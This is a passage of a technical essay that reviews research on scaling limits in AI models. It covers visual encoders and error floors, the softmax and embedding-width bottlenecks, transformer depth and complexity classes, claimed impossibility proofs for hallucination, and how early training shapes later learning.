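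Removing the encoder keeps more of the raw image but leaves the language model more to learn. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares models with and without an encoder by their loss on the text that accompanies images. On shuffled images, which have no layout left, their losses differed by at most 0.04 for five of six image types. The encoder's advantage therefore came from layout information, which matters most for reading text in pictures. The encoder-free models learned this information slowly during training, and for five of the six types, extra parameters did not give them more of it. This is not a permanent limit, because public encoder-free models with much more training do acquire layout information.

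### Questions that larger models still get wrong

The largest test of whether scale overcomes these problems is recent. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 open models from two families, InternVL and QwenVL, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. The language models inside them had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the images ranged from 224 to 4,096 pixels along the longer side. This gave 650 combinations of model, image size and benchmark. They fitted the error rate with a formula shaped like the Chinchilla law:

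error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, R is the number of tokens that represent the image, and e is the floor.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues also tracked each question across all the sizes and resolutions in a model series, and called each record a trajectory. Of 19,890 trajectories, 20.0 per cent had an average accuracy above 90 per cent, and 49.4 per cent fell in the middle range, where scale helped most. Another 30.7 per cent averaged below 20 per cent, a result they call a "cognitive ceiling".

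Models answered some of these questions correctly in some configurations, and the averages include runs on images too small to show the relevant detail. But low resolution does not fully explain the low scores. In a subset with enough data to check, 85 per cent of the low-scoring trajectories stayed below 20 per cent even in the quarter of configurations with the most compute. This group shrank to between 8 and 10 per cent of all trajectories under a stricter definition, which also required the model's probability for the right answer to stay nearly flat.

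Accuracy on the low-scoring questions averaged 8.6 per cent in those high-compute configurations. The questions had between two and eleven options, so random guessing would probably do better on most of them. The researchers had selected these trajectories for their low scores, which partly explains the result, but the models also seem to have converged on the same wrong answers. An encoder that merges two images could cause that, since a model that always gives the same answer for both will always be wrong about one of them. A bias shared by the language models or a mistake in the answer key could also cause it.

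The average floor was 0.155 for reasoning tasks and 0.073 for perception tasks, and it was higher for reasoning in all five model series. One would expect the opposite if encoders were mainly responsible. Floors for reading text and identifying objects were mostly close to zero. The highest floor, 0.78, was for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images. Reasoning about an image also requires seeing it properly, so the encoder could still be a cause, but the comparison points at least as much to later processing.

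The study could not settle the matter because none of its comparisons held the encoder fixed while everything behind it grew, which is the case premise 3 describes. N counts only the language model's parameters, and the larger models in a series often came with a different encoder, different training data or both.

The floors are extrapolations, and many are very uncertain. The median fitted floor was 0.001 for both kinds of task, the lowest value the fitting program could return, so a minority of difficult tasks produced the averages above. When the researchers resampled the images and fitted the formula again, the 95 per cent range for the InternVL3 series on one benchmark ran from 0.001 to 0.52, so the data are compatible with both no floor and permanent failure on about half of the questions. Of the 20 ranges, one for each model series on each benchmark, only one ruled out a floor close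 to zero. That range, for InternVL3.5 on another benchmark, ran from 0.44 to 0.48, but the estimate fell to 0.38 when the researchers restricted the exponents the program could choose.

R is also an imperfect measure of what a model receives. InternVL cuts an image into a grid of tiles that depends mostly on the image's shape, so for 70 per cent of questions the number of tiles was the same at 224 pixels as at 2,048, although the larger image had over 80 times as many pixels. QwenVL uses more tokens for larger images, and its errors fell as the token count rose. With its typical exponent of 0.17, ten times as many image tokens remove about a third of the error in the R term. Some of what might look like a ceiling for QwenVL models at one resolution is therefore error that users can reduce by raising the resolution, which takes more compute.

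A direct test would keep one encoder fixed, collect pairs of images to which it gives identical or nearly identical vectors, and attach language models of increasing size. If the encoder sets a ceiling, accuracy on those pairs should stay near 50 per cent at every model size, and rise when the encoder is replaced with one that separates them.

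## Limits set by a model's width and depth

A model may receive all the information it needs and still be unable to use it, because its vectors have a fixed length and pass through a fixed number of layers. Researchers have proved limits that follow from each of these constraints. More training or text can't remove these limits from a model of a given width and depth. But scaling usually changes the width and depth, so the ceiling argument depends on which kind of growth removes each limit and how much growth is needed.

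### Scoring every token with one vector

To predict the next token, a model scores each token in its vocabulary. It computes the score by multiplying its last vector entry by entry with a vector stored for that token and adding up the products. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may hold 50,000 tokens or more, while the vectors have only a few thousand entries, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

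The effect is easiest to see in a model of width one. Suppose the stored numbers are 2 for "table", 0 for "sofa" and −1 for "mat". The model represents the text so far as a single number, h, and the three scores are 2h, 0 and −h. "Table" ranks first when h is positive, and "mat" ranks first when h is negative. "Sofa" can never rank first on its own, because its number lies between the other two. A bias term, a constant added to a token's score, would fix this. If "sofa" had a bias of 1, it would rank first whenever h was close to zero.

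The probabilities are restricted too. Without the bias, the lead of "table" over "sofa" is exactly twice the lead of "sofa" over "mat" whatever the text, but real language has no such fixed ratio.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out the general case. Imagine a grid with a row for every context, meaning every text that could precede the next token, and a column for every token. Fill it with the model's scores. If the width is d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The rank of a grid is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others in this way, so the rank here is at most d. Now fill a second grid, A, with the logarithms of the true probabilities. A perfect model's scores must match A, except that softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, and such shifts change the rank by at most 1. It follows that:

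if d < rank(A) − 1, the model gives wrong probabilities in at least one context

The softmax bottleneck limits a model no matter how good its earlier layers are. Widening the model removes this limit, and a width equal to the vocabulary size is always enough.

Whether the rank limit matters depends on the rank of A, which nobody can measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the rank is high. They point out that "north" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they doubt that mixtures of a few hundred basic patterns could cover all such cases. They also propose computing several softmax distributions and averaging them, which removes the rank limit without extra width. On a standard collection of news text, this lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

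Despite the bottleneck, a model with a width of only two can give the most likely token a probability as close to the correct one as desired, for a vocabulary of any size, as Godey and Artzi prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026). Their proof places the tokens' vectors around a circle. A context vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest score, and a longer context vector raises its probability. Basri and Jacobs have shown something similar for several of the most likely tokens at once. A token whose vector lies well inside the circle, like "sofa" in the example, can never get the highest score, but *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports that this rarely happens in real models.

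Small models did seem to suffer from the bottleneck. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters fell and then rose again late in training. The finished models performed about 8 per cent worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to the larger ones. In the smallest models, the vectors in the last layer also came to point in similar directions at about the time performance dropped. To test the output layer separately, they froze several models and trained new output layers of restricted rank. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

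The frozen-model experiment shows that a narrow output layer hurts performance, although the timing of the two changes does not prove that one caused the other. Larger models are well above this threshold. GPT-3, for example, had a width of about 12,000. Godey and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the next-token probabilities need, using simple statistics on five-token sequences. The error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions and became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. Those statistics ignore longer contexts, so the true requirement could be higher.

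Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck now does its main harm during training. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates how the score of every token should change. This correction has one number per token, but the output layer compresses it to one number per dimension as it passes back to the earlier layers. In five families of models, this compression removed 95 to 99 per cent of the correction's size. The share of useful information lost may be different, and all of these models still learned to predict text well.

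In a controlled experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss in about a sixteenth of the training. Increasing the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points.

They also invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. A model of width 576 learned it when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 tokens, the model failed at every learning rate they tried, although the rule was the same and each token appeared about 300 times on average in the training data. A model of this width has more than enough capacity for the task, so the failure came from the learning process.

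Greater width therefore speeds up training and loosens the rank limit. Changing the design may also help. Godey and Artzi's quick fixes all slowed training, but *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a second route from the model's vectors to its prediction, which eases both the rank limit and the loss of signal.

### Searching with one vector per document

A related limit applies to search systems, including those that look up documents for language models. Many of them compress each document into a single vector in advance. They then encode the user's query as a vector and return the k documents whose vectors give the highest scores. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how wide the vectors must be for every possible set of k documents to be the top k results for some query.

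Their theorem assumes n documents and vectors of length 1. For every set of k documents, some query vector must score each member at least 2γ higher than every document outside the set. The width d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. In the proof, any two different sets each contain a document that the other lacks, and their queries must rank these two documents in opposite orders by a clear margin. This forces the query vectors at least 2γ apart. Spheres of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and a larger sphere of radius 1 + γ has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, there are 4,950 sets, and a γ of 0.1 requires at least four dimensions.

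For a million documents, the same γ gives a minimum width of 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The second figure is well above the width of most vectors in web-scale search, which have fewer than 1,000 entries, and close to that of the widest in research, which have about 4,096. But these minimums depend heavily on γ. If any gap will do, however small, a width of 2k + 1 is enough for sets of k from any number of documents, so five dimensions are enough for pairs. The gaps may then be too small to use. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a construction that, for pairs from 1,000 documents, guarantees a γ of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which ordinary rounding would wipe out.

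Bangachev and colleagues also prove that γ cannot be much larger than 1/(2√k) at any width. For sets of 100 documents, that limit is 0.05. No width can therefore achieve a γ of 0.1 for sets of 100 or 1,000, even though the formula gives minimum widths of 425 and 3,296. With a γ of 0.05, the formula gives 335 for sets of 100. They show that a width proportional to k × log(n/k) is enough to come close to the best possible γ. For a fixed k, each thousandfold increase in the number of documents adds the same number of dimensions, so a much larger collection needs only a modest increase in width. The width has to grow almost in proportion to k, however, so returning much larger sets requires a much wider model.

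Weller and colleagues tested real systems on a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each query, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 documents. Leading single-vector models struggled to find even 20 per cent of the right documents in their top 100 results. When the collection held only those 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60 per cent in its top two. BM25, a much older method that matches keywords, was almost perfect on the full set. Its score fell by more than 89 per cent on a version of the small set that replaced the items with synonyms.

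These scores do not show that the models had reached the limit set by the theorem. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough to separate every possible pair of 46 documents from the others. The models they tested had at least 1,024 dimensions. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) nevertheless attributes the failures on LIMIT to the vectors' limited width.

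More recent experiments suggest that the encoder limits retrieval. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the known right answers to calculate a good vector for each query directly. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 per cent of the right documents. Vectors from trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50 per cent. The table gives the results after extra training on each benchmark. BRIGHT is a set of questions that require reasoning to match with documents.

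| Model and benchmark | Right documents found, training queries | Right documents found, new queries |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, BRIGHT | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, BRIGHT | 98.2% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, LIMIT | 100% | 6.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, LIMIT | 100% | 99.8% |

The first three rows are single-vector models, which learned the training queries almost perfectly but failed on new ones. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token and can match words in the query with words in the document. Wikum and colleagues accept that a different training method might do better. Their calculation used the right answers, so it proves that good query vectors exist, but not that an encoder could compute them from the query alone.

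They also give a theoretical example of the same gap. In an artificial search task, a small network can represent a perfect encoder, but any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with vocabulary size. Ordinary training resembles such a learner under certain conditions. A different algorithm that processes the examples one by one solves the task quickly.

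The width theorem also applies only to systems that represent each document as a single vector. A language model that reads the documents keeps a vector for every token. When Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, the model answered every query correctly.

### Following a long list of swaps

Depth limits how many steps a model can take before it answers. Suppose five numbered balls sit in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a long list of instructions such as "swap the balls in places 1 and 3". A person who carries out 1,000 swaps one at a time needs 1,000 steps. A team could finish sooner if one member merged the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, another merged the next two, and so on, halving the length of the list each round. After ten rounds, one rearrangement would remain. A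 million swaps would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer has the same number of layers for every prompt.

A transformer might have a shortcut, because attention lets each layer draw on all the tokens at once. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes what such shortcuts can achieve. The relevant class is TC0, which contains the problems solvable by a certain kind of circuit. These circuits are built from simple gates, including gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the number of levels stays constant. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a proof that these circuits can approximate any transformer of fixed depth extremely closely. Roughly speaking, attention computes weighted averages, which a few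 levels of counting gates can also compute, so a fixed number of layers becomes a fixed number of levels. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without intermediate steps inside TC0.

Counting in parallel can establish at once, for example, whether a list contains an odd number of swaps. Finding the final arrangement is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from swapping 2 and 3 first. There are still constant-depth methods for four balls or fewer. For five, complexity theorists showed in the 1980s that the task is as hard as any in a class called NC1, which allows the number of levels to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

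Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through lists of swaps of every length in a single pass. If they are equal, a constant-depth method exists.

The result does not give a length at which a particular model must fail. If GPT-3 used the team's method and needed two layers for each round, its 96 layers would allow 48 rounds, enough for about 280 trillion swaps, far more than any prompt could hold. A real model that fails after 50 swaps has therefore probably not learned a good method, and the theorem does not explain its failure.

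Extra width does not remove the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth probably needs a width that grows faster than any fixed power of the input length to solve problems outside TC0. More width lets a model do more work in each round without adding rounds. A wide enough model could store the result of every possible list of swaps, but there are ten ways to swap two of five balls, so lists of 20 swaps alone would require 10²⁰ entries.

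Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough, because it provides enough rounds for merging. It also lets a transformer determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, another problem that probably lies outside TC0. Developers could provide this depth by repeating the same layers more times for longer inputs.

The other remedy is to write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers, so the model can record the arrangement after each swap and then needs only that record and the next instruction. Tracking the balls this way takes a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps. The number of written steps matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed models whose written steps grow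 only with the logarithm of the input length, and their later paper proves that such models remain inside TC0. Intuitively, so few tokens can form relatively few different sequences, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel.

A transformer that can write unlimited intermediate steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Its written tokens store the machine's memory, and it carries out each operation by writing another stretch of text. In principle, then, a transformer of fixed depth can do anything a computer can. In practice, resources and reliability limit it, because writing takes time, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and every written step is another chance to make a mistake. The limit set by depth applies only to answers given with little or no written work, and models trained to reason before answering already avoid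 it on many tasks.

### Proofs that cover every model

Some papers claim that no model, whatever its size or design, can be fully reliable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination, the fluent production of false statements, is mathematically inevitable.

Their first proof numbers a list of models and a list of inputs. It defines the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. The list of models can be infinite, as long as a computer program can generate it.

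The argument is valid, but the "truth" in it is invented to contradict the models. If input 7 asks for the capital of France and model 7 answers "Paris", the proof defines "Paris" as wrong. A program can also compute these invented answers, so some program outside the list gets every one of them right. For any single question, some possible model gives the right answer. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it does not show that models must make things up. It does not give an error rate, and it applies equally to a model with a search engine, and to people if a program could reproduce their answers.

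A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof has a small mistake. It pairs input k with the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model is still contradicted on only one input. Going through the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on would repair the proof, because every model would come up infinitely often. The objections to the first theorem would still apply.

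The third theorem uses a real question, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues show that any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, storing the corrections in a table would produce the algorithm that Turing ruled out. This limit applies to every computer, with or without tools, and to people too if a computer could in principle reproduce their reasoning. A model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. The theorem does not show how often hard cases arise, and programmers routinely establish that particular programs stop.

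A model with finitely many parameters can memorise only a finite number of unrelated facts. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 2.8 trillion bits, so the model could store the results of at most 2.8 trillion coin tosses. Human memory is also finite. Adding parameters raises the model's limit, and giving it a searchable database avoids the limit for any fact that someone has recorded.

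Mohsin and colleagues also estimate how many examples a model needs to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε. Their minimum grows in proportion to m/ε², so it rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. That rate makes sense if the examples contain mistakes. If they are all correct, a learner needs to see each fact only once. For a million equally common facts, about 17 million random examples would cover them all with at least 95 per cent probability. Rare facts would take longer, but because of a shortage of data rather than a structural ceiling.

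Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka's 2025 paper *Hallucination Stations* argues that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform. Above a certain complexity, it argues, models and the agents built on them can neither carry out such tasks nor verify the results. This account of the paper comes from a Polish news report, GeekWeek's *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* ("AI will hit a wall. They proved it cannot grow forever").

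The argument is sound for a single token. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion for GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore cannot complete a calculation that needs a trillion operations if it must answer in a single token. But after writing 100 tokens it has performed about 35 trillion operations, and a larger model performs more per token. A person working at one operation per second would need about 32,000 years to perform a trillion. An agent can also hand the calculation to an ordinary program, which is not subject to the model's limit.

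Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding it. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can take an impractical amount of computation, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. A model's computation per token is limited, but larger models, longer written work and outside programs all raise the amount of computation available for a task, so the limit does not support the headline's conclusion that AI cannot keep growing.

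## Whether what is learned first limits what can be learned later

The limits in the previous section come from a model's width and depth, however it is trained. The order of training could add another limit, but only if early learning permanently blocks some later learning and scaling doesn't fix this. Wang's model assumes that this blocking doesn't happen, so answering the question requires experiments.

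### Blurred images

A kitten that cannot see through one eye during an early window of development, called a critical period, may never see well with it, even after the eye is uncovered. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the networks on the sharp originals for another 160 passes through the data.

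If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-pass spell of blur did the most harm around the 30th pass, when the network was improving fastest, and little or no harm late in training.

Networks soon recovered fully from two other early disturbances, seeing the photographs upside down and learning the classes under swapped names. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, whereas from blurred photographs it learns that photographs have no fine detail.

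To see what had changed inside the network, they measured how strongly its output depended on the connections in each layer. Normally, the middle layers mattered most. When early training images were blurred, the last layer mattered most, because the earlier layers had no fine detail to process. The network reorganised if the blur ended soon enough, but if it ended later, the balance between the layers hardly changed afterwards, however long training continued.

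This is the kind of blocking that premise 3 requires, and adding layers, which is one form of scaling, made it worse. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports the same pattern in networks that combine input from two sensors. A temporary blur early in training did permanent harm, and the harm was greater in deeper networks.

But more data can remove the effect. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied networks simple enough to analyse with equations, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a grid of numbers. The task was to fill in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries, which is possible because every row is a mixture of the same five rows. They first trained the network on a more complicated table, built from ten rows, and then switched to the simpler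 one.

After training long enough on the first table, a three-layer network matched the known entries of the second but filled in the missing ones badly, because it had kept a more complicated pattern than the second table required. A small sample fits many patterns, and the network settled on one close to what it already had. With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries instead of 2,000, the larger sample ruled out the wrong patterns, and the early training made no difference. The lasting damage in this case therefore came from a resource limit, the amount of data on the second task.

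Deeper networks were again more sensitive to the earlier training, but they also had lower error without it. The error was then 0.0001 for the three-layer network, 0.053 for two layers and 0.795 for one.

### Lasting traces

What a network learns first can also shape its representations without preventing later learning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact, which they learned first, accounted for far more of the variation in their internal vectors. Teaching the hard fact first narrowed the difference but did not remove it, so order was only part of the cause.

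The imbalance affected later learning. The researchers trained a new classifier on the networks' internal vectors, using labels that both facts predicted equally well. When the facts were good predictors, the classifier relied mainly on the easy one. This bias in what a system learns next could matter whenever the easy fact stops predicting the label, but it is not a ceiling, because the hard fact was still available in the vectors.

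In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four small, pretrained image networks on a series of classification tasks and recorded how the networks' vectors for a fixed set of images moved. The main directions of movement during the second task spanned a space of 8 to 24 dimensions, which they call a scaffold. Later movement continued to fall more within that space than within matched random spaces.

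To check that the network's own history was responsible, Deng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on different second tasks, then gave both networks in each pair identical training. Each network's later changes favoured the scaffold of early directions from its own second task. When movement within the scaffold was penalised, the networks learned new tasks more slowly than under comparable penalties on random directions. So the early directions seem to help later learning in these networks. The researchers did not test whether the networks would have learned better with a different scaffold, or whether the bias towards the scaffold weakens in larger models.

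### Primacy bias and model size

The most direct test of whether scale removes these effects is Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They define primacy bias as the extent to which early data impair a model's fit to later data, and measure it with two copies of a model. One trains on the target data from the start. The other trains on different data first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. For a model with N parameters,

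primacy gap(N) = final target loss, other data first − final target loss, target data first

The definition requires the second phase to continue until neither copy improves. A positive gap is then a permanent cost of the early data.

Their first experiments used small image networks of different widths and three collections of simple pictures, including handwritten digits. In the first phase, the copy with the bad start trained on real pictures with fixed random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Swapping class names, which did no harm in Achille's experiments, is a milder change because pictures of the same thing still share a label. The second phase was four times as long, and one update in four still used random labels in both copies.

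Narrow networks with the bad start ended up clearly worse than copies that began with the target task. The gap shrank sharply as width increased and nearly vanished in the widest networks. The narrow networks weren't still fitting the early labels, since their accuracy on those had collapsed by the end. They also had enough capacity for the target task, because the copies that began with it learned it well.

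Harwani and Zheng think the explanation is spare capacity. They listed the units that responded most strongly at the end of each phase and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was largest in the narrow networks and generally fell along with the gap. Apparently, a wide network can learn the new task with units that the old one barely used, while a narrow network has to reuse units that the old task depends on. The evidence is a correlation, and the correlation was less clear when they counted only the most active units.

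If this is right, the number of parameters matters only in relation to what the model has to learn. Enlarging a network creates spare units if the data stay the same, but may create none if the data grow too. In that case, scaling up would never solve the problem for developers who follow the Chinchilla rule, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion.

The language-model experiments were meant to test this. The models had 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters and processed text as bytes. Half of them trained on English for the first half of training, and the others trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on three parts English to one part of the other material. Larger models trained for longer on more text. At every size, the models that began with other material finished with a clearly higher loss on English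 than those that began with English, whereas the gap in the image networks had vanished.

The published training schedule makes this result harder to interpret than it first appears.

| Parameters | Training steps | Bytes of text processed | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18,000 | 0.29 billion | 2.9 |
| 500 million | 54,000 | 0.88 billion | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 86,000 | 1.41 billion | 1.4 |

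The amount of text grew more slowly than the models, so the largest model had about twice as many parameters per byte of text as the smallest. This should have given it somewhat more spare capacity, but the gap remained. All three models also had little text by ordinary standards. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is very roughly 80 bytes per parameter, while the largest model here had 1.4. It therefore seems unlikely that this model had too few parameters for its data.

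A simpler explanation is that the two groups saw different amounts of English. At 1 billion parameters, the English-first model took 75,250 training steps on English and the others took 32,250. If more English would still have lowered the loss, the others would have finished behind even if order had no effect. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely long enough for the models to converge. If so, the extra English would not explain the gap, but the models saw so little text per parameter that the convergence claim is worth checking. An experiment that gave every model the same total amount of English, early or late, would show whether order matters.

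Their remedy, called Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the beginning. In the language-model experiments, each step had a 30 per cent chance of using text from a fixed sample of a tenth of the English corpus. With the number of steps unchanged, this exposure lowered the final English loss for every kind of early data, as well as the average loss over English and the other material combined. In separate tests on text classification, smaller models needed more exposure than larger ones to reach 90 per cent of the accuracy of a same-sized model that had begun with the target data. The smaller models needed it in up to 20 or 30 per cent of steps.

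The remedy also changes the mixture. It raises the expected number of English steps for the largest model from 32,250 to about 48,400, so part of the gain on English may again come from quantity. The better combined loss is harder to explain this way, because the model had fewer steps on the other material, although a more even mixture could also produce it. Either way, changing the schedule recovered some of the lost performance without adding parameters, so the original shortfall came from how the model was trained and was not inevitable for a model of that size.

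Developers usually train on broad English first and on code and mathematics later. Harwani and Zheng repeated the experiments in that order and found the same impairment. The remedy, early exposure, generally helped. But when the second phase of training for their smallest models contained no English, early exposure hardly changed the final loss on code or mathematics. It still helped with German and Finnish, which have less in common with English.

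### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments so far measure how early learning affects later performance. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that the damage from early learning can stay hidden, because a network may perform perfectly and still be badly organised inside.

Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of each pixel from its position. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site produced variations by altering the networks behind them. Over many generations, one lineage led to a skull. The researchers then took a network with the same layout but random parameters and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes repeated small corrections to the parameters.

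Since the input is only a position, one can also draw each internal unit's response as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are orderly. Left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output.

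Changing one parameter at a time shows why this might matter. In the bred network, changing some single parameters opens the mouth or makes an eye wink, and the picture is still a skull. In the trained network, such changes distort the picture in meaningless ways. The difference remained when the researchers varied the parameters in random directions to check for order spread across many units.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, as several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea occurs once and can vary on its own. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured entangled representations,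 and that these harm generalisation, creativity and further learning.

The order of learning is central to the explanation in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. The skull image's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so every later change built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished image and learned the two sides separately. The paper suggests that something similar may happen in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that has to do sums in calculus problems before it has learned arithmetic properly may develop a separate method for them. Merging the two methods later would be hard, if it is possible at all.

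That is close to premise 3, but the experiments don't establish it for large models. Each network learned a single picture. The paper leaves to future work the question of what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. With many skulls to draw, storing symmetry once might become the easiest solution. The experiments also did not vary network size to see whether the disorder grows or shrinks with scale. And since the training data included every pixel, there were no unseen inputs on which the orderly network could do better. The parameter changes show that the orderly network is easier to modify in sensible ways, but not that it can learn something the other cannot.

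Their evidence from language models is indirect. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. It may have acquired one general method of adding, or it may have seen enough examples to cover the cases separately, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Similarly, the Othello networks mentioned earlier represent the board, but a later analysis found that they compute it with a large collection of narrow rules.

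In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training produced the opposite of a fractured representation. They generated sequences from five parallel hidden processes and gave every combination of outputs its own token, so that the tokens themselves did not reveal the five parts. Describing the state of each process takes two dimensions, so a model that keeps the processes separate needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that represents every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Small transformers ended up using about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

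The researchers then made the processes depend on one another, so that describing each one separately lost some information. The models still learned the separate descriptions first, but later added dimensions that made their predictions more accurate, so the early representation did not prevent them from improving. The result shows that next-token training has no general tendency to fracture what models learn. It does not establish that large language models are well organised, because these were small models trained on artificial data whose parts were easy to define.

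*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the skull paper, also weakens the idea that gradient descent is at fault. The researchers train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal patterns, and penalise the first when its patterns are hard to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so the penalty pushes the first network towards them. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internal pictures than one trained without the penalty.

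Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. A small transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but solved new ones only after about 79,000. With the penalty, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the training of the second network. Both versions eventually reached the general solution, so in this task a poor early representation caused a long delay but no ceiling, and a different training signal removed most of the delay. They leave language models to later work.

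### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining is the largest early influence on a current language model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems, starts from the pretrained model. If reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that this base model already produces occasionally, pretraining determines what the finished model can do.

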